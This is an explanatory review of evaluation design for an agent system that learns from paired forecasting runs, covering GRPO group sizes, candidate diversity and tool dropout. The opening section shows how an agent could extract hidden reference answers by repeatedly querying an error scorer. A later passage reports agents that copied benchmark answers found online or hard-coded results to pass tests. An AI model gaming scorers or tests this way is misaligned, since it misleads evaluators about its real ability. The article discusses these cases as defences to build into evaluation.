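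The agent knows everything on the right-hand side, so it can calculate the true value $y_i$. In the temperature episode, the TimesFM forecast began at 26.578 degrees and had an MSE of 5.183. If raising that first value by 10 degrees had increased the MSE to, say, 6.705, the true temperature would have been 26.578 − (72 × 1.522 − 100)/20, or about 26.1 degrees. Scoring the original forecast and then a version with each hour changed in turn would reveal all 72 temperatures in 73 calls. Rounding the scores to three decimals barely hides the temperatures, since with a change of 10 degrees the error is below 0.004 degrees. Labels take even fewer calls. If there are five possible ranges for a share's return, four guesses are always enough to identify the right one.

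The published traces of the two forecasting episodes show nothing like this. But an agent can fit its forecast to the reference answer without planning to cheat, by trying a dozen small adjustments and keeping the one with the lowest error. It can't do this for its next forecast, when it has no reference answer. TimeClaw removes the scoring tools before the test tasks, which protects the test scores from such fitting but not the comparisons made during exploration, which supply the lessons.

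In Gao's system, the agent receives its task, the observations it is allowed to see and descriptions of its tools, but it cannot access the expected answers or the independent checker. TimeClaw could do something similar. Once all the branches had finished their forecasts, a separate program would score them all once, and the main agent would see the errors only then, before writing its summary. The agent could no longer look at one score before deciding whether to try another branch, but that seems a minor loss because the instructions already call for at least two branches in the first round.

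Hiding the scorer would also make exploration more like the test. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, Zhang (2026) points out that names and descriptions in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never uses the skill. The evidence concerns stored skills, but a scoring tool could have the same effect. An agent that knows a scorer is available may check its own work less carefully than one that has to commit to an answer.

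TimeClaw's separation of exploration data from test data has another gap besides the repeated station code. For finance, Liu and colleagues name one check, that no news article's web address appears in both sets. But two articles about the same share in the same week have different addresses and cover almost the same future prices. Nearby weather stations have a milder version of this problem. Separating the data by date, and by share as well as by article, would close most of the gap.

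### Answers that reached the agent anyway

Keeping the scorer away from the agent doesn't help if the agent can find the answer elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and used a language model to search part of the logs for shortcuts. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases where an agent found the reference answer online, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. A score based on the final answer would count those runs as successes. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests.

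In another case, the leak came from the prompt and not from anything the agents did wrong. An agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had worked examples in its prompt, and some of them were actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this by reading logs, but only after they had paid for the full evaluation, and they dropped the results. Comparing candidates wouldn't have exposed the leak, because every run started from the same prompt. It is therefore worth keeping the full trace of a winning run and not just its score.

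Disabling web search removes one way for an agent to get the reference answer. Chandra and colleagues repeated their test with web search disabled and found no sign that an agent had got around the restriction. Astra's score fell from 49 to 46 out of 50, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 46, so online answers can't explain most of their success. Chandra and colleagues still don't rule out leakage, because some of the specialists had used AI tools while working out the solutions. The risk is simpler when the task is to forecast past weather, since an agent with a web browser might find the archived temperatures faster than it could forecast them.

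## Why require two candidates, and are two enough?

A single forecast is hard to judge, even with a sound validity check and a trustworthy reference answer. An MAE of 1.585 degrees may be good for a stormy week but poor for a settled one. A second forecast of the same 72 hours gives the evaluator something to compare it with, and TimeClaw requires one before the episode can finish.

### The exploration contract

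Liu and colleagues call the conditions for ending an episode the exploration contract. The agent must produce at least two distinct, task-valid candidates, compare them, and finish with a summary of what it learned. If the system already has experience with that kind of task, the first round must include one candidate guided by the experience and one alternative. After the July storm episode, for example, one branch would follow the stored advice to use TimesFM, and the other would try something else. Without this requirement, both branches could follow the advice, and no later episode could show it was wrong.

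The printed prompt is looser than the contract. The agent should start at least two branches in the first round but needs to score only one valid candidate. It should compare two if "multiple reasonable candidates exist", unless "tool availability makes that impossible". The printed part of the prompt also omits the rule about pairing past experience with an alternative.

The exception for missing tools is sensible, since some tasks may suit only one tool. But the agent decides when the exception applies, and it can also skip the comparison by judging its second candidate unreasonable. The software doesn't prevent this, because it saves a note after a single score. Liu and colleagues don't report how many episodes met the full contract. Their published exploration examples all have two branches, but they picked those examples to keep the figures readable, so the usual number could be higher.

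### Scoring runs against each other

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to score runs relative to one another. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a language model attempts the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the better attempts become more likely. The attempts at one problem form a *group*. If run $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the run's *advantage* is

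$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

With a single run, the reward equals the group average, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. The same happens when every run in a group earns the same reward. Rewards can't be used to rank the runs in such a *zero-variance group*, and GRPO sets their advantages to zero.

When two runs have different rewards, the better run always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse run −1, because each reward is half the gap away from the mean and the standard deviation is also half the gap. The temperature and share-price episodes therefore get identical advantages, even though the gap between the two errors was about ten times as large for the share price (though the units differ).

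A third run restores some of the lost detail. With invented scores of −1.6, −1.8 and −5.3, the advantages are about 0.77, 0.65 and −1.41, which reflect that the first two runs were close and the third was far behind. But larger groups don't remove the problem entirely. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) points out that if one run scores 0.001 and the rest score 0, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns a trivial difference into a strong signal.

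TimeClaw doesn't use this formula. It ranks candidates by their errors and keeps the errors in its notes, so the margin is still available. But the margin can be lost when the agent turns a comparison into advice. For example, the recommendations from both forecasting episodes leave out how far ahead TimesFM was.

### How often candidates tie

Suppose each run passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ runs in a group pass with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. These are the only ways for pass/fail scores to tie, so

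$$P(\text{zero-variance group}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If two runs each pass half the time, the chance that both pass or both fail is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%. If eight runs each pass 5% of the time, the chance that all pass or all fail is about 66%, almost all of it from the $0.95^8$ chance that all eight fail.

| Chance that a run passes | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs | 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
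| 20% | 68.0% | 41.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |

Very easy tasks have the same problem, since swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to find the success rates at which groups of eight reliably contain both a pass and a failure. At least 80% of groups do so only if the success rate is between about 18% and 82%.

Real problem sets contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems that a small Llama model had attempted 64 times each. Groups of four would tie on 59% of the problems, groups of eight on 44% and groups of 64 on 17%. The model solved 11% of the problems either every time or never, and if its true success rates on those are exactly 100% or 0%, no group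 size can separate its runs on them. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured similar shares of ties during training on another set of maths problems: 62% with four runs per problem, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32.

Ties of this kind matter for TimeClaw's label tasks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 on its own correctly labelled the past temperature trend 98.0% of the time and the future trend 52.1% of the time. Two independent runs with those success rates would tie in 96% of episodes on the past trend and 50% on the future trend, and more often if some samples are harder than others. With a 96% tie rate, 300 practice episodes would produce only about 12 rankings.

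Two different forecasts of 72 temperatures, however, will almost never have exactly the same MAE. Koyluoglu found a similar contrast with an agent that writes financial research reports. When a language model scored the reports by the share of criteria they met, only 1.1% of 352 groups tied, compared with 51% for maths and 68% for code, where the scores were pass or fail.

Adding a quality score to a pass/fail task has a similar effect. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) does this for robot-control models, so runs with the same outcome can still differ in score. With the total number of runs held fixed, the benefit was largest for groups of eight, smaller for groups of 16 and almost nothing for groups of 32, where ties were already less common. This supports TimeClaw's use of errors instead of completion, because a finer score makes small groups more useful. Two valid forecasts will therefore rarely tie,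 though the winner may have won by chance.

### One run compared with five

In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), the Youtu-Agent Team ran the two tests missing from TimeClaw's ablations. In one, the system learned from single runs, and in the other, it learned from several runs without scores. This system also learns only by adding lessons to the prompt.

The model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, attempted each of 100 maths problems five times with a code interpreter. If a group contained both winners and losers, the same model summarised each attempt, explained why some had succeeded and others had failed, and extracted a short lesson. The system then used the lessons to add, change or delete entries in a list. After three passes through the problems, the team tested the list on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and averaged 32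 attempts at each problem:

| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Written by the model without practice | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| From single runs | 80.4% | 69.3% |
| From groups of five, without reference answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| From groups of five, with reference answers | 82.7% | 73.3% |

Single runs and groups of runs without reference answers each raised the scores by at most 1.4 points. Groups with reference answers raised them by 2.7 and 5.4 points. This is the most direct evidence for TimeClaw's central idea, that a system needs both several runs and a reference answer to learn useful lessons.

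The size of the effect is less certain. The single-run version appears to have made a fifth as many attempts, about 300 instead of 1,500, so some of its disadvantage may come from less practice. A fairer test would give it five times as many problems. Each exam also has only 30 problems, so the 4.0-point advantage of groups over single runs on the 2025 exam equals about 1.2 problems. Repeating each problem 32 times makes the scores on those problems more precise but doesn't show how well the lessons would work on others.

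The team also tested lessons for web searching. On a small set of questions, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.6% with the full method, and stayed at 66.7% when the lessons came from groups without reference answers. The gain would be one question if the set had 51 questions, which fits these percentages. A smaller model, QwQ-32B, fell from 27.5% to 25.5% with lessons.

None of these tests used groups of two, so they support comparing several runs without showing how many are enough.

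### Can two runs match sixteen?

The best evidence for pairs comes from training model weights. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models on maths problems with GRPO, using groups of either two or 16 runs. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models trained with pairs achieved 98.1% of the performance of those trained with groups of 16. Training with pairs took one-eighth as many runs and 21% of the time.

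The 98.1% makes pairs look somewhat better than they are because it includes what the models could do before training. Across the 25 published comparisons of average accuracy, groups of 16 added 17.0 points and pairs added 15.9, or about 94% as much. Pairs did worse in 19 of the 25 comparisons, usually by a point or two and at most by 4.9, which is still a very good result for one-eighth of the runs.

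Pairs work this well because training averages over many of them. A correct run gets an advantage of +1 if its partner is wrong and 0 if its partner is also right, so its average advantage is $1-p$, the chance that the partner fails. Success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than success on an easy one, even though no single pair provides an estimate of the problem's difficulty.

Bay and Yearick seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They calculated how many runs a group needs for its average update to reach 95% of the size it would have with an unlimited group. A problem the model solves half the time needs 11 runs, and one it solves 5% of the time needs 69. With the common group size of eight, the average update for the harder problem is only 54% of full size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* likewise recommends pairs mainly for problems with success rates of 30–70%, and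 warns that below 10% a pair will often contain two failures.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether each analysis counts runs from one visit to a problem or from all of training. Bay and Yearick consider a single visit, whereas Wu and colleagues consider a whole course of training, in which the model returns to the problem many times. If a problem has a 5% success rate and 16 runs are available, one group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing both a success and a failure, while eight separate pairs have a 55% chance that at least one pair does. Spreading the runs over several visits therefore barely lowers the chance, and Wu and colleagues note that the later pairs may do better because the model has improved. The argument fails if the model sees the problem only once, since a single pair has a 9.5% chance of containing both outcomes.

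Other experiments suggest that small groups do worsen results, especially on hard tasks. *DiffGate* (2026) reports that cutting groups from 16 to four lowered GRPO's results by 1.9 points on average, and by 3.3 points for a very small model learning maths. For an agent that answers questions by searching, *Search-E1* (2026) found that going from five runs to three lowered the score by 0.9 points, because groups of three often contained only successes or only failures. On Kaddour's artificial task, where an untrained model succeeds about 0.4% of the time, GRPO's final error was 19.4% with groups of four, 4.4% with groups of 32 and 5.6% with groups of 64. *R$^3$L* (2026) tested groups of four, eight and 16 on agent and maths tasks and recommends eight as a compromise, since larger groups brought diminishing returns.

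Several of these experiments gave the larger groups more runs in total, so they don't show how to divide a fixed number of runs among problems. Koyluoglu tested this with 128 runs per training step. When the training program chose problems at random, four problems with 32 runs each gave an accuracy of 41.6%, and 32 problems with four runs each gave 40.9%. When the program favoured problems that the model sometimes solved, 32 problems with four runs each gave the best result, 42.9%. An evaluator who can choose practice tasks of medium difficulty can therefore use smaller groups and cover more tasks.

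Koyluoglu also found that avoiding ties isn't enough. Across ten ways of dividing the runs, the share of zero-variance groups that the selection method removed did not correlate with the improvement in accuracy. The mix of difficulty within each training step predicted the improvement much better, although increasing that mix directly helped less than expected.

### From weight updates to written lessons

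When TimeClaw scores answers as right or wrong, two wrong labels tie, so there is no basis for ranking one above the other, whether the goal is to adjust weights or write advice. A language model can still read the two failed runs and suggest what went wrong, but without a successful run it has to guess which change would have helped. The Youtu-Agent Team's system skips such groups.

The benefit of repeated visits applies only partly to TimeClaw. Its published algorithm goes through each practice instance once, so a hard instance doesn't get more pairs later. But its rules apply to a whole type of task, and different instances can contribute to the same rule. With 600 runs and a 5% success rate, 300 instances with two runs each would produce about 28 mixed groups (those with both a success and a failure), while 75 instances with eight runs each would produce about 25. Pairs are therefore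 at least as productive as groups of eight for learning general advice about a type of task. To learn how to solve a particular hard instance, the agent needs more attempts at it.

The averaging that makes pairs safe in weight training is much weaker with written lessons. Wu and colleagues' models trained on about 150,000 runs even with pairs, and each update changed the weights only slightly, so a misleading pair did little harm. A written lesson such as "prefer TimesFM for storm-affected series" can change the agent's choice every time it appears in a prompt. TimeClaw partly protects against this by revising its rules after every ten notes and giving each rule a confidence value and a record of its evidence. It can also keep a doubtful rule out of prompts until the rule has more support. Liu and colleagues don't test these protections separately. Ten episodes are also far fewer than the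 thousands of pairs behind Wu and colleagues' result, which they established only for pass/fail rewards.

Some findings from training a model's weights have no clear equivalent when lessons are written as text. When Kaddour removed zero-variance groups (those whose runs all tie on reward) from GRPO, the final error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. This was probably because training reused each batch several times, and the tied groups helped keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. The result is therefore not a reason for TimeClaw to write lessons from ties.

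### What another candidate costs

TimeClaw explores 300 samples per task, so two candidates per sample means at least 600 runs per task, or 10,200 if it explores all 17 tasks. Liu and colleagues say a full exploration takes about a day on two graphics cards and uses a substantial number of tokens. For comparison, the Youtu-Agent Team spent about $18 on 1,500 maths attempts, including writing the lessons. A third candidate per sample would increase TimeClaw's number of runs by half.

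For forecasting tasks, a third candidate could be worth the extra computation. Liu and colleagues name eight forecasting tools as examples, which makes 28 possible pairs. With two candidates per episode, 300 episodes would compare each pair about 11 times if the agent spread its choices evenly. Three candidates allow three comparisons per episode, so the same number of episodes would compare each pair about 32 times, with 50% more runs. The evidence wouldn't quite triple, because comparisons within an episode all depend on the same weather or the same share. The extra forecast also doesn't need a full sub-agent, since the system could run another forecasting model in the background and score its output, as FASE does with the tools its agent didn't choose.

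For label tasks, it makes more sense to add runs only after a tie. Wu and colleagues tried a version of this in a longer training run, where they generated new pairs whenever the existing ones tied. This did better than groups of 16 and took less time. In TimeClaw, two wrong labels could trigger a third run, provided it starts without access to the scores. Two right labels suggest that the sample is easy, so the next run would probably be more useful on a different sample.

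Extra attempts at hard tasks can also produce poor examples. In *Search-E1*, the agent attempts each question several times and learns from the successful runs. Raising the attempts from five to ten produced successes on more questions but improved the final score by only 0.2 points. Most of the extra successes came from questions that the agent rarely solved, and those runs tended to be long and inefficient.

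## When do two candidates count as different?

TimeClaw's exploration contract calls for at least two distinct candidates, but Liu and colleagues don't define "distinct". The definition matters because a second candidate can differ from the first in some way and still add nothing to the comparison.

### Four tests of difference

Two runs can differ in their text, the tools they call, their output, or their strategy, meaning the overall plan for solving the task. Runs that differ in one of these ways often match in another, as five pairs of runs on temperature tasks show. The last pair comes from a published TimeClaw episode, and the others are invented.

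| Pair of runs | Different text? | Different tools? | Different output? | Different strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same TimesFM forecast with the explanation reworded | Yes | No | No | No |
| A TimesFM forecast, and the same forecast with 0.1 degrees added to every hour | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| TimesFM applied to all 14 days, and to the last 3 days only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A line fitted to daily averages, and a comparison of the two weeks, both giving the label "stable" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
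| Two TimeClaw branches that labelled a past trend | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the TimeClaw pair, the task was to label the temperature trend over the past 14 days. Both branches followed the same rule of averaging each day's readings, fitting a line to the averages and applying the thresholds in the prompt. One branch first called a tool that lines up a storm report with the readings, then answered "increasing". The other correctly answered "stable". The rule gives only one correct label for those readings, so the branches disagreed because one misapplied the rule, not because they had different plans.

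The pair with 0.1 degrees added shows how easily an agent could meet a minimum count. Both forecasts are valid and every number in them differs, but their scores can hardly differ at all. For two forecasts $a$ and $b$ of the same $n$ values,

$$|\text{MAE}(a) - \text{MAE}(b)| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i - b_i|,$$

because at each hour one forecast's miss can exceed the other's by no more than the gap between them. Two forecasts that are 0.1 degrees apart therefore have MAEs within 0.1 of each other. In the July storm episode the MAEs differed by 0.236, so the two forecasts must have been at least 0.236 degrees apart on average. A system could calculate this distance before any scoring, without the reference answer, and ask for another candidate if the first two are too close. A large distance doesn't guarantee a clear winner, though. If one forecast is a degree too warm at every hour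 and the other a degree too cold, they are two degrees apart and tie.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) found a similar pattern of small variations in a search task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to find the highest value of a hidden function by querying points of its choice. It often settled on a local peak early and used most of its remaining query budget on nearby points. A rule that rejects only exact repeats would count each of these new points as distinct. Simple scripted search strategies beat the models on every task and at every budget.

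Differences in text are the easiest to measure but the least informative. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compared two standard text measures with human judgments of whether solutions to maths problems took different approaches. One measure counts shared word sequences, and the other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Neither matched the human judgments well. Training often made solutions look more varied while the range of approaches shrank.

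Making the model choose words more randomly doesn't solve this either. *StraTA* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, found that a model still produced very similar strategies for the same task even with more randomness. Its method therefore drafts more strategies than it needs and keeps the ones farthest apart. But it measures distance with embeddings, so some of the strategies it keeps may differ mainly in wording.

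People can judge fairly consistently whether two solutions use the same strategy if they have a clear definition. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) says two mathematical solutions use the same strategy if they share a plan, invariant, decomposition or substitution, whatever their wording or notation. Two mathematicians used this definition to label 600 pairs of solutions as the same or different. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An automatic classifier then reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84 on other pairs. The classifier is accurate enough to compare averages over many problems, but it would misjudge a fair number of individual episodes.

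For agents, the evaluator also has to decide which differences matter. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, let the user choose. They trained agents to do household tasks in a text simulator called ALFWorld, rewarding either variety in the types of action or variety in the places visited. They then measured how far apart the successful runs were on both scales:

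| Training rewarded | Success rate | Variety of actions | Variety of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 91.6% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Success and varied actions | 86.8% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| Success and varied places | 90.5% | 0.060 | 0.132 |

One agent took the most varied actions and another visited the most varied places, so which is more diverse depends on whether we compare actions or places. The model trained only for success didn't take more varied actions when it was penalised for repeating words. Variety also helped agents cope with change. When something in the environment changed on tasks with known alternative solutions, Fu and colleagues' method raised success by 7.5 percentage points compared with training for success only.

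TimeClaw could choose its definition in the same way, based on the rule it is meant to produce. If the rule will recommend a forecasting model, the candidates should use different models. If the rule will set how much history the model gets, the candidates should use the same model with different amounts of history. A check that compares only tool names would reject candidates of the second kind as duplicates.

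### Why branches should not see one another

Two candidates can use different tools and still depend on each other. If an agent has seen a forecast from TimesFM, it may keep its next forecast close to that one or deliberately move away from it. Agreement between the two forecasts is then weak evidence, because the agent may have copied the first. Agreement is better evidence when the branches couldn't see one another. If several such branches agree on an answer that contradicts the reference, the reference may be wrong.

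*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026) describes two problems with trying tools one after another in a single run. An early failure can end the search before the agent reaches a useful tool. If the agent carries on, the failed attempt stays in its prompt and can influence later choices.

The BRIA system gives each option its own branch. A branch receives the task, the goal, its assigned option and the results of any tools the agent called before the split. It doesn't receive the agent's earlier reasoning or anything from the other branches. When all the branches finish, the agent compares their results and keeps the useful ones.

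In one task, the agent had to find a video game purchase made on a particular date and could search two databases. BRIA opened a branch for each database. One branch found nothing relevant, and the other found the game's title, price and purchase method in a collection of customer records. A competing agent that searched step by step found a purchase record with the category "Accessories" but no game title, and concluded that it couldn't answer.

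The clearest test of branching used 75 planning tasks. The agents received every tool they needed, mixed with about three times as many misleading ones, so skill at finding tools made no difference. With GPT-6 Luna, branching raised the success rate from 48% to 88%. The gains were much smaller for Gemini 3.8 Flash (96% to 98.7%) and GLM-5.3 Flash (92% to 97.3%), which had little room to improve.

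Mazhar and colleagues didn't test branches that could read one another's results, so this experiment shows that branching helps, but not whether isolating the branches does. In a related test, the agent couldn't choose which results to keep, and every branch's results went into its prompt. Scores fell by 2.3 to 6.9 points on one benchmark, but stayed the same or rose slightly on the other. So unneeded results from other branches can distract an agent, but don't always.

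BRIA's branches may only read data, so that one branch can't change the conditions for another. This restriction doesn't limit TimeClaw, because its forecasts don't change the weather record. An agent that edits files or places orders would need a separate copy of the environment for each branch.

Isolated branches can't copy each other, but they may still make the same choice if they use the same language model, prompt and stored rules. TimeClaw's two temperature forecasts differed because the main agent's hints named different models.

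Branching later in the run can also produce variety. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, returned to decisions partway through a successful run and tried other actions from there. With the same number of model requests, this produced more distinct successful runs than starting from the beginning each time. When they compared runs that had all started from the beginning, 79% of the comparisons fell in the first fifth of the run, so later decisions had few alternatives.

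### When an agent settles on its favourite tools

Variety can also shrink from one episode to the next. If TimesFM wins a few early comparisons, the agent may keep choosing it and never learn whether Sundial would have done better. Liu and colleagues use the term *tool-prior collapse* for when an agent settles on a few familiar tools before it has made enough comparisons to justify the preference. A preference for TimesFM learned from hundreds of fair comparisons would not count as collapse.

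*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) shows the same behaviour in a setting where the right choice is known. In each of 30 runs, an agent had 50 chances to delegate work to one of two other agents, one of which was better. Most language models settled on one agent within the first few rounds and chose it nearly every time after that, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard rule called UCB, which favours options with good results or few trials, mostly chose the better agent but kept trying the other.

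Liu and colleagues track concentration with entropy. If the agent has used tool $i$ a total of $n_i$ times on a type of task, then

$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the agent always uses the same tool, and highest when it uses every tool equally. If the agent has used three tools 9, 4 and 0 times, their shares are 69%, 31% and 0%, so $H$ is about 0.62 with natural logarithms, compared with a maximum of 1.10. This is the entropy of roughly 1.9 equally used tools. An evaluator can't tell from a fall in entropy alone whether the agent has collapsed or learned, since both concentrate its choices. The evaluator also needs to know how many comparisons each tool has had.

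TimeClaw counters collapse with *tool dropout*, which randomly hides heavily used tools from new branches. If $n_{\min}$ is the number of uses of the least-used tool, the chance that tool $i$ stays visible is

$$p_{\text{keep}}(i) = \left(\frac{1 + n_{\min}}{1 + n_i}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ hides popular tools more often. With $\alpha = 1$, the most-used tool in the example stays visible with probability (1 + 0)/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the agent then uses only the neglected tool until it has been used four times, the others become easier to see again:

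| Tool | Uses | Chance of staying visible | Chance once tool C has 4 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formula depends only on how often the agent has used each tool, not on how well the tools performed. The agent therefore keeps trying a poor tool as long as it has used that tool less than the others. UCB avoids some of this waste by taking results into account.

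With few tools, strong dropout could even reduce the variety within an episode. If the system applies dropout independently to each tool in each branch, a branch in this example has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of having only tool C available. Two branches would both have only tool C in about 52% of episodes. This is less likely in TimeClaw because its library is much larger, and the system can protect important tools from dropout.

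That protection also covers any tool that the main agent names in a hint, which creates a different problem. In both published forecasting episodes, the main agent's hints included TimesFM and Chronos-2. If it keeps suggesting the same pair, dropout can't remove either one from a branch that is told to use it. The main agent's habits would then limit exploration, even though the branches have plenty of other tools.

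Liu and colleagues tested dropout on four types of task: forecasting, predicting the MACD indicator, judging how news relates to prices, and labelling past trends. Dropout raised coverage, meaning how many of the visible tools the agent used early in exploration, and lowered the share of all tool use that went to the five most-used tools.

This shows that dropout changes which tools the agent uses. Liu and colleagues didn't compare final accuracy with and without dropout, so their results don't show whether the agent learns better rules. Coverage can also rise for trivial reasons. In the past-trend episode, the extra call to line up the storm report counts as using another tool, although both branches followed the same rule.

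### Counting distinct successes

A variety score that ignores results would reward an agent for failing in many different ways. Ko and colleagues avoid this with *effective strategy diversity* (ESD), which counts only strategies that succeed:

$$\text{ESD} = \frac{U}{K},$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct successful strategies and $K$ is the number of valid runs. "Valid" here means that the run ended without a system failure or missing model output, so a run that failed the task still counts in $K$. To find $U$, Ko and colleagues group successful runs that differ only in superficial details of their actions, using a separate rule for each benchmark.

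The failures stay in the denominator because the agent used part of its budget on them. Consider two invented agents with ten valid runs each:

| Agent | Successful runs | Distinct successful strategies | ESD | Strategies per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ESD ranks agent B first, whereas dividing by successes alone would rank agent A first, even though A failed eight times out of ten and found fewer strategies.

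ESD counts a strategy that appears once the same as one that appears many times. Ko and colleagues therefore also report a version that replaces $U$ with $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy, in bits, of the distribution of strategies among successful runs. If six of ten runs succeed, with four using one strategy and the other two each using a different one, ESD is 0.3 and the entropy version is about 0.24.

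The score depends on the number of runs. If a task has only three possible strategies, ESD can reach at most 0.3 with ten runs and 0.1 with 30, so comparisons between agents need the same number of runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* instead compared exactly eight correct solutions from each training method on each maths problem. This shows how varied the successes are, regardless of how often the model fails. But this requirement excluded 59 of the 500 problems, because at least one method had fewer than eight correct solutions.

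ESD is hard to apply to forecasts because they have no natural cutoff between success and failure. An evaluator could set a maximum error, as Ko and colleagues did when they counted a run on a shopping benchmark as successful if it scored at least 0.9. The ESD would then depend partly on that limit.

### Does more variety mean better exploration?

The most direct support comes from *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI research agents eight machine-learning problems, such as improving fairness or learning from few examples, with up to 100 steps per attempt. At each step, an agent changed the code and tested the result. The researchers represented each version of the code as an embedding that largely ignores changes such as renamed variables, and measured diversity as the average distance of these embeddings from their centre.

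Diversity and performance were positively correlated on five of the eight problems. The correlation was 0.84 for continual learning, where a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and 0.63 for learning from few examples. It was slightly negative for causality (−0.20) and privacy (−0.13), but the data for both are also consistent with no relationship.

These correlations don't show that diversity caused the better results. Claude Code, which had the lowest diversity, stopped early and completed only 7% of its steps on average, while The AI Scientist completed all of them. More steps give an agent more chances both to vary its code and to find a good result. Diversity also didn't predict which language model worked best within the same agent. The AI Scientist had the best result on four problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro but on only one with GPT-5, although its diversity was higher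 with GPT-5 (28.5, against 20.9).

*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding the amount of exploration fixed. One of its two artificial worlds is a small programming language whose manual is wrong about 31 rules. An AI system can make up to 48 tool calls to test programs and see their output. It must then solve 70 new tasks without running any code.

All 30 attempts, three by each of ten systems, used 45 to 48 calls, but scores varied widely. Kimi K3 scored 79.0% in one attempt and 5.7% in another. One call can contain several tests, but the number of tests is no better a guide to the score. In their best attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol ran 131 tests and scored 88.1%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran 210 and scored 12.9%. A single well-chosen test can matter more than dozens of others. In GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt, one call in the first round revealed two rules that affect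 51 of the 70 tasks, and its score rose from 11.0% to 81.9% in that round.

Scores also depended on how the tests were chosen. The median was 67.4% when systems chose their own tests, 41.2% when they had to repeat the tests from their best attempt, and 5.7% with a fixed set of randomly generated tests. The first figure has an advantage because it is the best of three attempts, while the others come from single attempts. In the second world, which uses logical proofs, systems scored about the same whether they chose tests or repeated them. Rankings in the two worlds were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.35), so a good explorer in one setting may be a poor one in another.

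These results show a drawback of isolated branches. A branch can't learn from what another branch has found, whereas an agent in *ExplorationBench* could use each result to choose its next test. Isolation therefore suits comparisons between known options, such as forecasting models, better than a search where the next test depends on earlier results.

### Measuring what exploration missed

An evaluator can measure how much the agent lost by not finding better candidates, instead of counting the ones it found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measures how well an agent could have done by making the best use of what it had discovered. The gap between that result and the best possible one is due to exploration, and the rest of the agent's shortfall is due to poor use of its discoveries.

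*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) applies a similar split to simulated laboratory work. An agent has 60 measurements to find a good protein variant among 160,000 possibilities. Each measurement is noisy, so the agent can use some to re-test promising variants instead of testing new ones. The evaluator knows every variant's true value, and the highest is 8.762. The *exploration loss* is the gap between 8.762 and the true value of the best variant the agent measured. The *selection loss* is the gap in true value between that variant and the one the agent finally picked.

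Karim and Keon tested five language models on an artificial landscape and on real data for two proteins, including one called GB1. They compared the models with simple scripted rules, such as one that mostly tries small changes to its current best variant:

| | Re-tests, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
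| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

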